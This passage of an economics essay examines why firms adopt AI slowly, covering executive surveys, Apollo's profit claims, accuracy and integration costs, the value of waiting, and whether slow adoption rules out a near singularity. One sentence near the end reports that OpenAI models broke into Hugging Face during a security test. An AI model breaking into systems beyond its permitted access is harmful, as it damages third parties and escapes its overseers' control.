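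The survey's figure of 69% of firms using AI gives larger firms more weight, because three of the four national surveys weight firms by employment. The sample covers only firms with ten or more employees. Yotzov and colleagues explained both points in slides they presented in June 2026.

More than two thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, for an average of 1.5 hours, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Their staff may use it more, since executives were among the lighter users in OpenAI's records.

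More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. Some of the firms must have adopted AI only towards the end of that period, which left little time for an effect. Executives would also struggle to notice a gain of 1% or 2% among everything else that changes sales. But if AI had transformed many of these firms by the end of 2025, their executives would surely have noticed.

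The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or about 0.7% a year. Employees in the United States, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

These averages are rough because the executives chose between options such as a small or a large positive effect, which the researchers counted as 2.5% and 7.5%. An executive who expected AI to double sales per employee would also have counted as 7.5%. The highest possible average was therefore 7.5% over three years, so the survey could not have detected a widespread expectation of explosive growth.

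### Apollo's claim of zero payoff

In *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, a note of October 24, 2026, Apollo's chief economist, Torsten Slok, wrote that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech."

Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*, reports Slok's evidence that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at the "Magnificent Seven", a group of very large technology companies, but flat at the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 share index. Slok also cited the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, which showed no lift from AI. He concluded that mainstream companies were pulling back and had begun to treat spending on AI as a cost to control.

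The comparison doesn't quite match the claim, because the 493 include dozens of technology companies, such as Oracle and Palantir. Slok's August note, *The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (2026), had looked at separate sectors outside technology. It found that health-care margins had halved since 2015, while consumer staples margins had stayed near 6%. But a decline that started in 2015 must have other causes, which could easily hide a modest gain from AI.

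Yu and colleagues find higher profits at some companies outside technology. They compared each company with itself over time, after allowing for conditions that affected all companies in a given year. Relative to a score of 1, a score of 3 went with profit margins 2.7 percentage points lower, and a score of 5 with margins 12.6 points higher. This dip and rise resembles a productivity J-curve. At technology companies, a score of 5 went with margins about 5 points higher, and there was no clear dip.

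The researchers present their results as correlations, and the 12.6 points should not be taken as the effect of AI. Only 19 companies outside technology had reached a score of 5, and the standard error implies a range of roughly 4 to 21 points. The average margin in the whole sample was about 12%, so if AI had caused the difference, it would have roughly doubled a typical company's profits. More likely, companies that were already doing well could afford to invest heavily in AI, or those with the most to gain from AI went furthest in adopting it.

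Even if these estimates were the true effects of AI, the average margin would hardly change. Using the 2025 shares for companies outside technology and finance, each score's contribution is its share of companies multiplied by its difference in margin:

| Score | Share of companies | Difference in margin (points) | Contribution to the average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.1% | −1.7 | −0.3 |
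| 3 | 47.5% | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| 4 | 10.9% | +2.4 | +0.3 |
| 5 | 5.7% | +12.6 | +0.7 |

The total is about −0.6 points. When the researchers compared companies only with others in the same sector and year, the dip at a score of 3 was no longer statistically significant, and the total was about +0.1 points. Slok's flat average is therefore what we would expect if a few companies gained a lot while many others were still paying for projects that had not yet produced much.

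Profit margins can also fail to reflect gains that go to customers. If every insurer handles claims more cheaply and competition pushes premiums down, margins stay flat and policyholders get the savings. Revenue per worker may not rise either, because each policy brings in less money.

Other studies find signs of gains, though none shows that AI caused them. In the Census data, firms that used AI in more functions and for more tasks reported better commercial performance. Chatterji and colleagues found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT Enterprise tended to have higher revenue per employee, but the relationship was no longer clear after they controlled for assets, size and industry. Yu and colleagues found no significant link between AI and revenue per employee. Their estimate for non-technology companies with a score of 5 was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 7% either way,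 so they could have missed a useful gain.

The strongest evidence comes from American manufacturers. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used data for 2017 and 2021 and found causal evidence that AI hurt manufacturers' performance at first and improved it later. This contradicts a literal reading of "zero", although the data predate ChatGPT and cover industrial uses rather than office chatbots.

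The evidence for Slok's claim that mainstream companies are pulling back is mixed. The BTOS share and Ramp's index both rose through the summer of 2026, but the share of workers using generative AI fell in the third quarter. Token use by OpenAI's customers was still accelerating in March, but those figures would not show a later pullback. Apollo's chart a year earlier showed AI use falling at large firms, but that decline soon reversed.

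Slok has been less certain himself. In February he wrote that AI's effects might take time to appear in economic data, or might not, according to Fortune (2026). Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. Lichtenberg reports that Hatzius has found slower employment growth in the non-manufacturing industries where more firms use AI. If AI is the reason, it has begun to affect jobs in more firms than the executives reported.

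The evidence supports a weaker version of Apollo's claim, that by late 2026 AI had not visibly raised the average profits or productivity of large companies outside technology.

### Why large gains on tasks can disappear in the totals

Yotzov and colleagues cite experiments that found large gains from AI on particular tasks in customer support, writing, legal analysis, consulting and programming. National figures can still be flat, because a gain on one task affects them only in proportion to that task's share of all work.

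Suppose people spend a share h of all working hours using AI, and in those hours they get k times as much done as they otherwise would. If everything else stays the same, total output rises by

h × (k − 1)

In August 2024, generative AI use took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of American work hours. If AI made people 50% more productive during those hours, total output would rise by between 0.25% and 1.75%. Even a 1.75% rise would be hard to see if it were spread over two or three years.

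KPMG's consultants reported saving ninety minutes a day, nearly a fifth of an eight-hour day. If such consultants made up 2% of a firm's staff, their savings would amount to less than 0.4% of the firm's working time.

Under this formula, AI would have a large effect on the economy only if people used it for much more of their work or k became very large. The formula doesn't cover agents that work unattended, because they can produce output without taking up anyone's hours. Growth from these agents would not be limited by how long employees spend with a chatbot.

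Economists who use this kind of reasoning reach very different totals, depending on how many tasks they think AI will affect and how much it will save on each. Yotzov and colleagues cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. They also cite Briggs and Kodnani's estimate that generative AI alone could raise labour productivity by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years, or about 16% in total. The estimates use different measures of productivity, but that explains only a little of the gap.

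National statistics are also too imprecise to reveal a small gain quickly. Brookings notes that in January 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of jobs for March 2025 by 898,000, or about 0.6% of all payroll jobs. If output were unchanged, this revision alone would raise measured output per worker by about 0.6%, nearly as much as American executives expect AI to add in a year.

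Building AI can raise output long before using it does. Five technology companies spent $412 billion on capital investment in 2025, equal to about 1.3% of American output, according to TechInformed. Hatzius expects the AI boom's boost to growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Faster growth during the boom, or slower growth after it, is therefore poor evidence of whether the firms buying AI have become more productive.

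Finally, saving time on one task may not increase a firm's output. If a bank's analysts write credit reports in half the time but the loan committee still meets once a month, customers don't get their loans any sooner. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Alex Imas points out that researchers running experiments usually give participants a narrow, well-defined task, tell them to use AI and often train them first, while employees mostly have to work out for themselves when and how to use it. He cites a survey by the consulting firm BCG in which only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

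## Why do firms take so long, and are the delays getting shorter?

Firms usually take years to depend on an AI system, even though they can subscribe to one in minutes. Sometimes the AI is not accurate enough, or making it accurate costs too much. More often, the firm needs time to reorganise its work, connect the AI to its records, decide who is responsible for mistakes, and judge whether to commit now or wait for a better system. Better AI is quickly removing the cost problem, but it does much less to speed up reorganisation and can even give firms a reason to wait longer.

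### The cost of accuracy

If a hospital would dismiss a radiologist for misreading one X-ray in ten, it can't replace that radiologist with a program that makes as many mistakes. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied this standard to 414 visual tasks in American businesses, such as checking products for defects. The researchers asked people familiar with each task how accurate a worker had to be. They then estimated the cost of building and running an equally accurate computer-vision system for five years, and compared it with the cost of the workers' time.

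In one example, a bakery employs five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. They spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, so a camera that spotted spoiled food could save the bakery about $14,000 a year. A custom vision system would cost far more than that. Across the economy, automation made financial sense for only 23% of the wages that firms paid for visual tasks. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, 80% of these tasks were technically feasible to automate, so cost ruled out most of the automation that was already possible.

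Accuracy gets expensive very quickly. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, the amount of training data a system needs is proportional to

(1 − a)^(−1/0.12)

where a is the accuracy. Halving the error rate therefore takes about 2^8.3, or 320, times as much data. The exact multiple is uncertain for the most demanding tasks, because the systems behind the formula were at most 95% accurate and about 40% of the visual tasks require more than that.

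Firm size also matters, because a small firm must recover the same development cost from fewer hours of work. In this model, even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. Free data, free computing and minimal engineering would raise the share of wages worth automating from 23% to only 49%. But if one system could do each task for the whole economy, the share would be 88%. Svanberg and colleagues doubted that suppliers would reach this scale soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may not find cancer in ultrasound scans, and persuading thousands of firms takes a long time.

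However, a firm doesn't have to automate a task completely. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that choose how accurate a system to buy and leave the remaining work to people. It measures that work by the uncertainty a person still has to resolve. Suppose an inspector has to decide which of ten equally likely faults a part has, and the AI narrows the choice to two. The uncertainty falls 70%, from 3.3 bits to 1 bit. If the inspector's time is proportional to uncertainty, the AI saves 70% of that time even though it doesn't identify the fault.

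More accuracy stops being worth paying for when the next improvement costs a firm more than the labour it saves, which for many tasks happens well before full automation. Li and colleagues estimate that at the level of individual firms, about 11% of the wages paid for visual tasks are worth automating, and that most of the saving comes from partial automation. They argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. If they are right, some of the shallow use reported in today's surveys is not a delay.

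Language models have changed these costs, because a firm can buy a model that already does many tasks fairly well. In Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues' *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), people with experience of each job judged the output of 41 language models on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They judged that a manager would accept the work without edits 60% of the time. The work matched an average worker's quality 49.7% of the time and exceeded it 27% of the time. The success rate was lowest in legal work, at 49.8%, and highest in written tasks in installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%.

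The 49.7% is an average over all 41 models, including small and old ones, so it doesn't show how well the most advanced models do. Yu and colleagues nevertheless cite this study as evidence that even those models can't match an average worker on most tasks.

The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half, and by the third quarter of 2025 the figure was above 70%. A tenfold increase in task length lowered the success rate by only about 6.6 percentage points. If the trend continues, models will succeed on 88% to 97% of these tasks by 2030. Mertens and colleagues consider this a fast scenario, because developers may not be able to keep increasing computing power at the same pace. But the models they tested are now at least a year old, so the success rate is presumably higher today.

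An AI that succeeds at a task 70% of the time can save a firm time, but someone still has to check all its work. Suppose an employee needs 90 minutes to write a report and 15 minutes to check the AI's version, and rewrites every bad one from scratch. At a 60% success rate the AI saves an average of 39 minutes per report, and at 70% it saves 48. If a process consists of five such tasks in a row and each one succeeds independently 70% of the time, the whole process succeeds without correction only 17% of the time. At 95% per task, it would succeed 77% of the time.

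Better AI weakens this cause of delay more than any other, partly because AI has become so cheap. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents per question in early 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. Prices fall about 75-fold a year just after AI first reaches a given score and about 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because competition quickly removes the premium developers can charge at first.

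Other estimates differ. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier research in which the cost fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark but only 3.2-fold on another. Roodman and Bye also warn that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what firms pay. Even the slowest of these figures is much faster than Svanberg and colleagues assumed in 2024, when they expected computing costs to fall by 22% a year. (Their figure covers only the price of computing, while the newer estimates also include the effect of better models.)

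If checking a photograph costs about as much as answering one of those science questions, the bakery could now check a thousand photographs a day for 40 cents. But checking ingredients takes the five bakers only 0.3 of a full-time job in total, so automating it wouldn't let the bakery cut a whole position. The bakery saves money only if it rearranges the day so that the bakers do something useful with the freed time.

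### Reorganising the work

The electric motor is the classic example of slow reorganisation. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) summarises a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David on the motor's spread through American factories. About twenty years after Edison opened his first power stations, electric motors still drove very little factory machinery, and they did not supply half of its power until around 1920.

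In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The first factory owners to buy electric motors mostly kept this system, so their machines stayed near the shafts. Some replaced the steam engine with one big motor. Others used "group drive", in which several motors each turned a section of shaft that ran a group of machines.

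The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order materials passed through the factory, and move them when the product changed. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey, since the walls no longer had to support shafts. A repair in one department no longer stopped the whole plant. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the savings in energy mattered less than the extra output that factories got from the same labour and equipment.

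Owners waited mainly because their old factories still worked. Replacing a serviceable building just to use electricity better was usually unprofitable, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003). Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914, and engineers and architects needed years of practice with the new factory designs.

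The gains from electricity were eventually large. For about three decades, American manufacturing output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labour and capital used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year on the same measure, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. David and Wright attribute the boom to electricity combined with a change in the labour market. The end of mass immigration from Europe helped to raise industrial wages by 50% to 70% relative to prices, which led employers to hire more carefully and keep workers longer. Economists chose electricity as an example because it eventually succeeded, so it doesn't show that every slowly adopted technology leads to a boom.

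Many firms today add AI without changing how they work, much as early factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts it had driven. An insurer might, for example, give its claims staff a chatbot but keep the same forms, approvals and deadlines. The Census figures on tasks are consistent with this, since most American firms that use AI use it only to assist their staff.

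Reorganisation also makes a firm look less productive at first and more productive later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explained this in their theory of the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to invest in new procedures, cleaner data and staff training, which its accounts and national statistics mostly don't count as investment. While employees build these assets, they produce less measured output, so productivity looks lower than it is. Later the assets raise output, and because they were never counted as an input, productivity looks higher than it is.

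Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output a year. It assigns five of them to redesign its work around a new technology for two years, so measured productivity falls by 5%. In the third year all 100 return to production and together produce 110 units. Measured productivity is then 10% above its starting point, but it takes the firm that whole year to make up the ten units it lost during the redesign. An economist who looked at the firm after one or two years would conclude that the technology had failed.

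The measured fall can also be a real loss if a firm's new tools don't suit its old management practices. McElheran, Yang and colleagues found such a fall, followed by a recovery, among American manufacturers, and company filings show a similar pattern in profit margins. Management also seems to matter for everyday use. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makridis in which frequent AI use correlated most strongly with whether workers understood their employer's plan for it. This may be partly because firms that already use AI a lot find it easier to explain their plans.

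Better AI shortens reorganisation only indirectly. A smarter chatbot will not change who has to approve a claim, just as a more powerful motor would not have moved the machines in a steam-age factory. But offices have some advantages over factories, because they rarely need a new building and can run the old and new procedures side by side. AI agents could also fit into existing procedures much as a new employee does, which would let a firm benefit before it reorganised. New firms avoid much of the problem because they have no old procedures to replace.

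### Data, integration and liability

Mertens and colleagues gave each model everything it needed to do the task in a single prompt. But an employee may have to find the contract in one system, the customer's history in another and the latest price in a colleague's email. Mertens and colleagues point out that gathering this information can be difficult or costly, and that regulations may prevent it. Their success rates therefore measure what AI can do once a firm has gathered the information.

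Some of the necessary data exists only inside the firm. In one of Svanberg and colleagues' case studies, a manufacturer of industrial parts wanted customers to photograph a broken part so that a program could identify the replacement. A general model is unlikely to have been trained on enough pictures of that company's parts to identify them all. The company would have to provide the pictures, and might not want to share them with an AI vendor that also serves its competitors.

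Integration means connecting the AI to the systems where a firm keeps its records and does its work. Access rights are a common difficulty. A human-resources assistant that can search every file might tell any employee what their colleagues earn, so the firm must make it follow the same permissions as its other software. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) lists this among six recurring obstacles, along with scattered data, security rules, having no one accountable for the system, unchanged work habits and running costs.

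Costa argues that deployment, not the quality of models, now limits what companies get from AI. His main evidence is a 2025 report from MIT's Project NANDA, which found that about 95% of companies' generative-AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. He explains this by listing six stages a project must pass: choosing a model, integration, governance, redesigning the work, getting staff to use it and producing a financial result. If 61% of the projects that reach each stage pass it, about 5% pass all six.

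This arithmetic can't confirm the theory, since other survival rates would give other totals and Costa describes his own as illustrative. The 95% figure also doesn't mean that 95% of pilots failed, because a pilot can save time or teach a firm something without visibly changing its profits. And Costa works for HCLTech, which sells this kind of deployment work. Still, at his rates, if every project chose a capable AI model and nothing else changed, the share that survived would rise only from 5% to about 8%. He accepts that the quality of the model may matter more for small organisations with simple data and few regulations, which face fewer of these obstacles.

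Liability also limits adoption. Suppose an insurer saves $20 by letting AI settle a claim without a person, and each wrong decision costs $2,000 in compensation and legal fees. The insurer gains only if the AI makes fewer than one extra mistake per hundred claims. A cheaper model hardly changes this calculation, because running any model costs far less than $2,000. The insurer may also want a person to sign off on decisions so that someone can explain them to a regulator or a court.

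Better AI helps with some of this work. More accurate models make fewer expensive mistakes, and AI that writes software can presumably write much of the code that connects systems. An agent could also search messy records that older software couldn't read. Li and colleagues model how firms would behave and find that many more tasks become worth automating when firms share the cost of developing one agent, but they don't measure agents at work.

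Even so, some decisions may remain with people. In a project like KPMG's, AI could help sort the documents, but the firm still has to decide which ones are correct and who may see them.

### The value of waiting

A firm that could profitably adopt AI today may still do better by waiting, because next year's AI will probably be better and cheaper. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) presents a theoretical model of this decision. Gaurav Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, which invests in AI and business software.

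In his model a firm has three options. It can deploy AI fully now, which earns money immediately but requires an investment it can't recover. It can wait to see how much the technology improves, and deploy later only if that looks profitable. Or it can run a pilot, a small trial that earns nothing directly but teaches the firm how to use the later technology better.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how the options compare over five years, ignoring interest:

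| Option | Cost | Earnings | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 | 3 a year for five years | 5 |
| Wait a year, then deploy | 4 | 4 a year for four years | 12 |
| Run a pilot for a year, then deploy | 1 for the pilot, then 4 | 4.5 a year for four years | 13 |

Deploying now is profitable but is the worst of the three options. Waiting a year loses 3 in earnings but saves 6 in costs and adds 1 to earnings in each of the next four years. The pilot is worth running because it costs 1 and adds 0.5 a year to earnings for four years, or 2 in total.

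If a thousand firms faced these numbers, all of them would run pilots in the first year and none would deploy. A survey that counted any use of AI would show universal adoption, even though firms barely depended on it. Actual surveys show a milder version of this pattern, in which many firms use AI but few depend on it. This doesn't prove that firms have good reasons to wait. As Tewari notes, a firm with many disconnected pilots may be building useful skills or may be failing to commit.

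There is some evidence that firms wait deliberately. Tewari cites a 2026 study by Gandhi and colleagues, who found that firms whose employees' work was more exposed to generative AI cut their investment after a widely used AI assistant became public in late 2022. Gandhi and colleagues interpret the cut as firms waiting to learn more. Tewari's own numbers are illustrations, not estimates of what firms actually pay or earn.

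An important part of the model is how much a system can improve after the firm has installed it. Tewari describes this with a fraction ρ (rho). If the technology improves from m0 to M, a system that the firm has already installed performs as if the technology had reached

m0 + ρ(M − m0)

ρ is near zero for a custom system built tightly around one old model, and near one for a subscription whose supplier replaces the model automatically. In one of Tewari's calculations, raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the best choice from running a pilot to deploying immediately.

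This helps explain why firms have adopted chatbots faster than they have reorganized their work around AI. A chatbot subscription costs little, improves without any effort from the firm and is easy to cancel, so the firm gains almost nothing by waiting. Rebuilding a claims department around AI costs a lot, and the firm may have to do it again if a better system comes out that works differently.

Better AI can therefore lengthen this delay. Suppose that after the first year, the firm without a pilot learns that waiting another year would cut the cost from 4 to 2 and raise yearly earnings from 4 to 5. Its net gain would be 13 if it waited and 12 if it deployed immediately. If waiting a third year would cut the cost to 1 and raise yearly earnings to 6, the net gain would be only 11, because two years would remain. The firm should therefore deploy after two years. In general, a firm gains by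 waiting another year if the cost saving plus the extra future earnings exceed the earnings it gives up that year.

Falling prices alone can't justify waiting for long. If a system's whole cost started at 10 and fell 13-fold a year, it would be about 0.8 after one year and 0.06 after two. The first year of waiting would save 9.2, but the second would save only 0.7, less than most useful systems would earn in a year. After that, only better quality, or cheaper integration and reorganisation, could make further waiting worthwhile.

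Competition also shortens the wait. In the example, a firm should deploy at once if running a pilot first would lose it customers worth more than 8. Paying for a pilot also gives a firm no advantage over one that waited if the firm learns only the quirks of one product. It has to learn something that will still be true of the next model, such as how to judge the quality of an answer or which cases need a person.

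### Caution about harm

Firms and governments may also hold back because they don't yet know how much harm AI could do. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have studied how fast a society should adopt a technology that is very productive but might be dangerous. According to Yu and colleagues, they found that it is best to adopt such a technology slowly at first and then faster.

Adopting a technology gradually can make sense because some harm is hard to undo. If every industry adopts it at once and it proves dangerous, many will be unable to escape consequences they could have avoided by letting a few industries go first. Each year without a disaster is some evidence that the technology is safe, which makes it reasonable for more industries to adopt it.

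Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technology is dangerous, and that if it is, a disaster has a 30% chance of revealing this in any given year. After n years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

p = 0.2 × 0.7^n / (0.2 × 0.7^n + 0.8)

This is about 15% after one year, 8% after three and 4% after five. An industry where a disaster would cost four times as much as the technology is worth should adopt it when p is below one in four, so it can start immediately. An industry where a disaster would cost ten times as much should wait three years, and one where it would cost twenty times as much should wait five. (This simple rule leaves out the extra value of learning more before doing something irreversible, which would make all of them wait longer.)

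Acemoglu and Lensman's result describes the pace of adoption that would be best for society, and firms may well move faster. A company that adopts AI gets most of the benefit, but its customers, its suppliers or the public often bear part of the harm. Yu and colleagues point to the opposite effect in supply chains, where a manufacturer may hesitate to automate its orders if a mistake could stop production at the companies that buy its parts.

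The adoption data can't show how much caution matters. American firms' use of AI sped up during 2026, as this theory would predict for a technology that had not yet caused a disaster. But adoption speeds up early in any S-shaped curve, and it did so for hybrid corn and the video recorder, which hardly anyone feared.

It isn't clear whether better AI weakens this cause. A more reliable system makes fewer ordinary mistakes, and years of safe use should reassure people, but a more capable system can also do more damage if something goes wrong. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be slower when the technology improves faster and when the possible damage is larger. The speed of improvement matters because a fast-improving technology will be worth much more later, and spreading it before anyone understands its dangers may put more at risk. Safe experience with an old model is also weaker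 evidence about a new one with new abilities.

### Which delays are getting shorter

Firms clearly start using new methods sooner than they used to, as a comparison of gradient boosting and transformers shows. Cheap subscriptions are a large part of the reason, because they spare firms most of the cost of making a model accurate and let them easily reverse an early decision to adopt.

The time from first use to reorganised work has probably fallen much less. Svanberg and colleagues explain why cheaper AI has a limited effect on the total cost. When one part of the cost falls quickly, it soon becomes too small to matter, and any further fall in the total depends on the part that falls most slowly.

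Suppose a project costs 10, of which 4 pays for the AI and 6 for integration and reorganisation. If the price of the AI falls 13-fold a year and the other costs fall by 10% a year, the total changes like this:

| | AI | Integration and reorganisation | Total | Fall in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 4.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 | |
| After one year | 0.3 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 43% |
| After two years | 0.02 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 14% |
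| After three years | 0.002 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 10% |

By the third year, the project's cost falls at almost exactly the same rate as the cost of integration and reorganisation, and even free AI would make no noticeable difference. If agents could halve the cost of that work every year, the project's total cost would fall to 1.5 after two years instead of 4.9. How fast the remaining delays shrink therefore depends more on whether AI can do the integration and reorganisation than on the price of AI.

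## Does slow adoption by firms show that the singularity is not near?

Firms take years to reorganise around AI, and cheaper AI does little to hurry them. The argument from this delay to a distant singularity has four steps:

1. A singularity would transform the economy abruptly.
2. An abrupt transformation requires firms to adopt AI fast.
3. Firms adopt AI slowly.
4. So no singularity is near.

Step 3 is only partly true. The share of American firms using AI is rising fast by historical standards, but most of these firms use it lightly. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) take much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* and find that AI's effects on productivity have been small so far. The argument also depends on the unstated assumption that adoption will stay slow, because a singularity in 2032 would not require firms to have adopted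 AI quickly in 2026.

Whether steps 1 and 2 hold depends on the kind of singularity. A growth singularity is by definition an abrupt transformation of the economy, so step 1 holds, and step 2 is plausible as long as existing firms produce most of the output. An intelligence explosion could begin without changing anything at an insurer or a farm, so step 1 can fail.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case

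Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case that AI will change the economy slowly. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay of April 2025 treats AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity or the internet, and they expect its transformative effects to take decades. O'Reilly, which published Naimat's count, has also published a commentary recommending the essay as an alternative to the belief that AGI is near and will lead to a singularity.

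Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that different factors limit the speed of each of the four stages between a new method and reorganised work. Researchers have to solve open problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that AI researchers are unusually bad at finding new paradigms. Companies then have to build useful products. Users' habits change slowly, though fairly predictably. Changes to organisations and laws often require many parties to act together, so their timing is hard to predict. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

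The guide adds that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that were not slowing it down, because earlier software had already captured most of the easy gains. In some fields, competition also offsets the benefit. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write twice as many motions, the lawyers are more productive but the case doesn't end any sooner.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after OpenAI added its reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Although most American doctors used AI in some way, the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

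The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence of slow human habits than it seems. The guide also reports that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing a model for the user automatically. Much of the delay must therefore have come from a menu that most people never opened. OpenAI removed that obstacle with one product update, but a supplier cannot remove a hospital's rules on who signs a diagnosis.

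Their claim most relevant to an intelligence explosion is that innovation depends on feedback from use. A developer releases a product, users discover where it fails, and the developer fixes those failures, which makes riskier uses possible. A driverless-car company, for example, can learn about rare events only by driving many miles, and it can't responsibly drive those miles until the car is fairly safe. If all AI progress worked like this, slow adoption would also slow the improvement of AI.

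The claim is strong for driving, surgery and running a factory, but weak for mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check an answer without involving a customer. AI research is closer to programming, since a company can run the experiments itself, although large ones are slow and expensive.

### An explosion inside a few laboratories

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion could happen inside a few AI companies whatever other firms do. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes the version that dominates discussion in San Francisco, in which AI becomes "godlike nearly instantaneously" after it passes some threshold. Smith doubts that this is the right thing to argue about. But a survey of dentists and retailers would probably look much as it does now whether such an event were one year away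 or fifty, so we can't use the survey to determine which is true.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that self-improvement will not lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the AI system, and better technical design doesn't remove them. They also argue that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so institutions have time to respond.

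Narayanan and Kapoor's account of deployment is a good answer to people who expect the economy to change suddenly, but it is much less informative about how intelligent an AI could become inside a laboratory. They write that their slow timelines do not assume that capabilities will stop improving. Their framework is therefore compatible with very rapid progress in AI, and anyone who cites it as evidence that such progress is far off has misunderstood it.

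Harm also depends less on deployment than they suggest. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own security test, so no customer had to adopt them for the break-in to happen.

The outside obstacles matter more for building AI, because laboratories need chips, electricity and money. Some of the money comes from customers, so if firms lost interest, AI companies would have less to spend on research. But even shallow adoption can bring in a lot of money. If customers spent 1% of American output on AI, they would provide more than $300 billion a year, about three quarters of what the five technology companies with large AI budgets invested in 2025. Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly even though most firms still use AI lightly.

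In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. Testing that claim requires evidence from AI research rather than surveys of firms. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) lists four possible results of such self-improvement: a singularity, a steeper trend, a one-time boost, and a continuation of the present trend. In a footnote to the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if someone achieves recursive self-improvement.

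*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a related criticism. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but rejects the inference that AI therefore resembles past technologies. Electricity also spread gradually, but unlike AI, it could not help design improved versions of itself. We would expect slow early effects both from an ordinary technology and from an extraordinary one whose larger effects had not yet begun.

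### Moll and Imas on double-digit growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) avoid this dispute by agreeing with the other side that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening and will continue. They still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, compared with about 2% now.

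Moll and Imas are arguing against people close to the AI industry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could raise growth to about 10% to 15% a year. The essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has written of 30% or more. The Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas has advised people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas interpret as growth of 100% a year.

Moll and Imas recommend thinking about levels of output before growth rates. An economy that grows by 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30. Anyone who finds a hundredfold increase in one generation implausible has reason to hesitate before predicting 16.6% annual growth over that period.

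Moll has also bet on his view. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he loses if inflation-adjusted American output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year at any time up to the end of 2033. The terms exclude rebounds from recessions and count only humans as persons. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill, and two other bets on the same terms brought the stakes to $240,000 against $60,000.

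At these odds, Moll's side gains on average if the chance of such a year is below 20%. The bet is consistent with his stated view but doesn't fully express it, since someone who put the chance at 15% could sensibly take the same side. The bet also uses a threshold of 15%, not 10%.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

Economists who expect modest growth mostly base their argument on bottlenecks, which some of them call weak links. If production needs several kinds of work in fixed proportions and only one kind speeds up, the others soon limit output.

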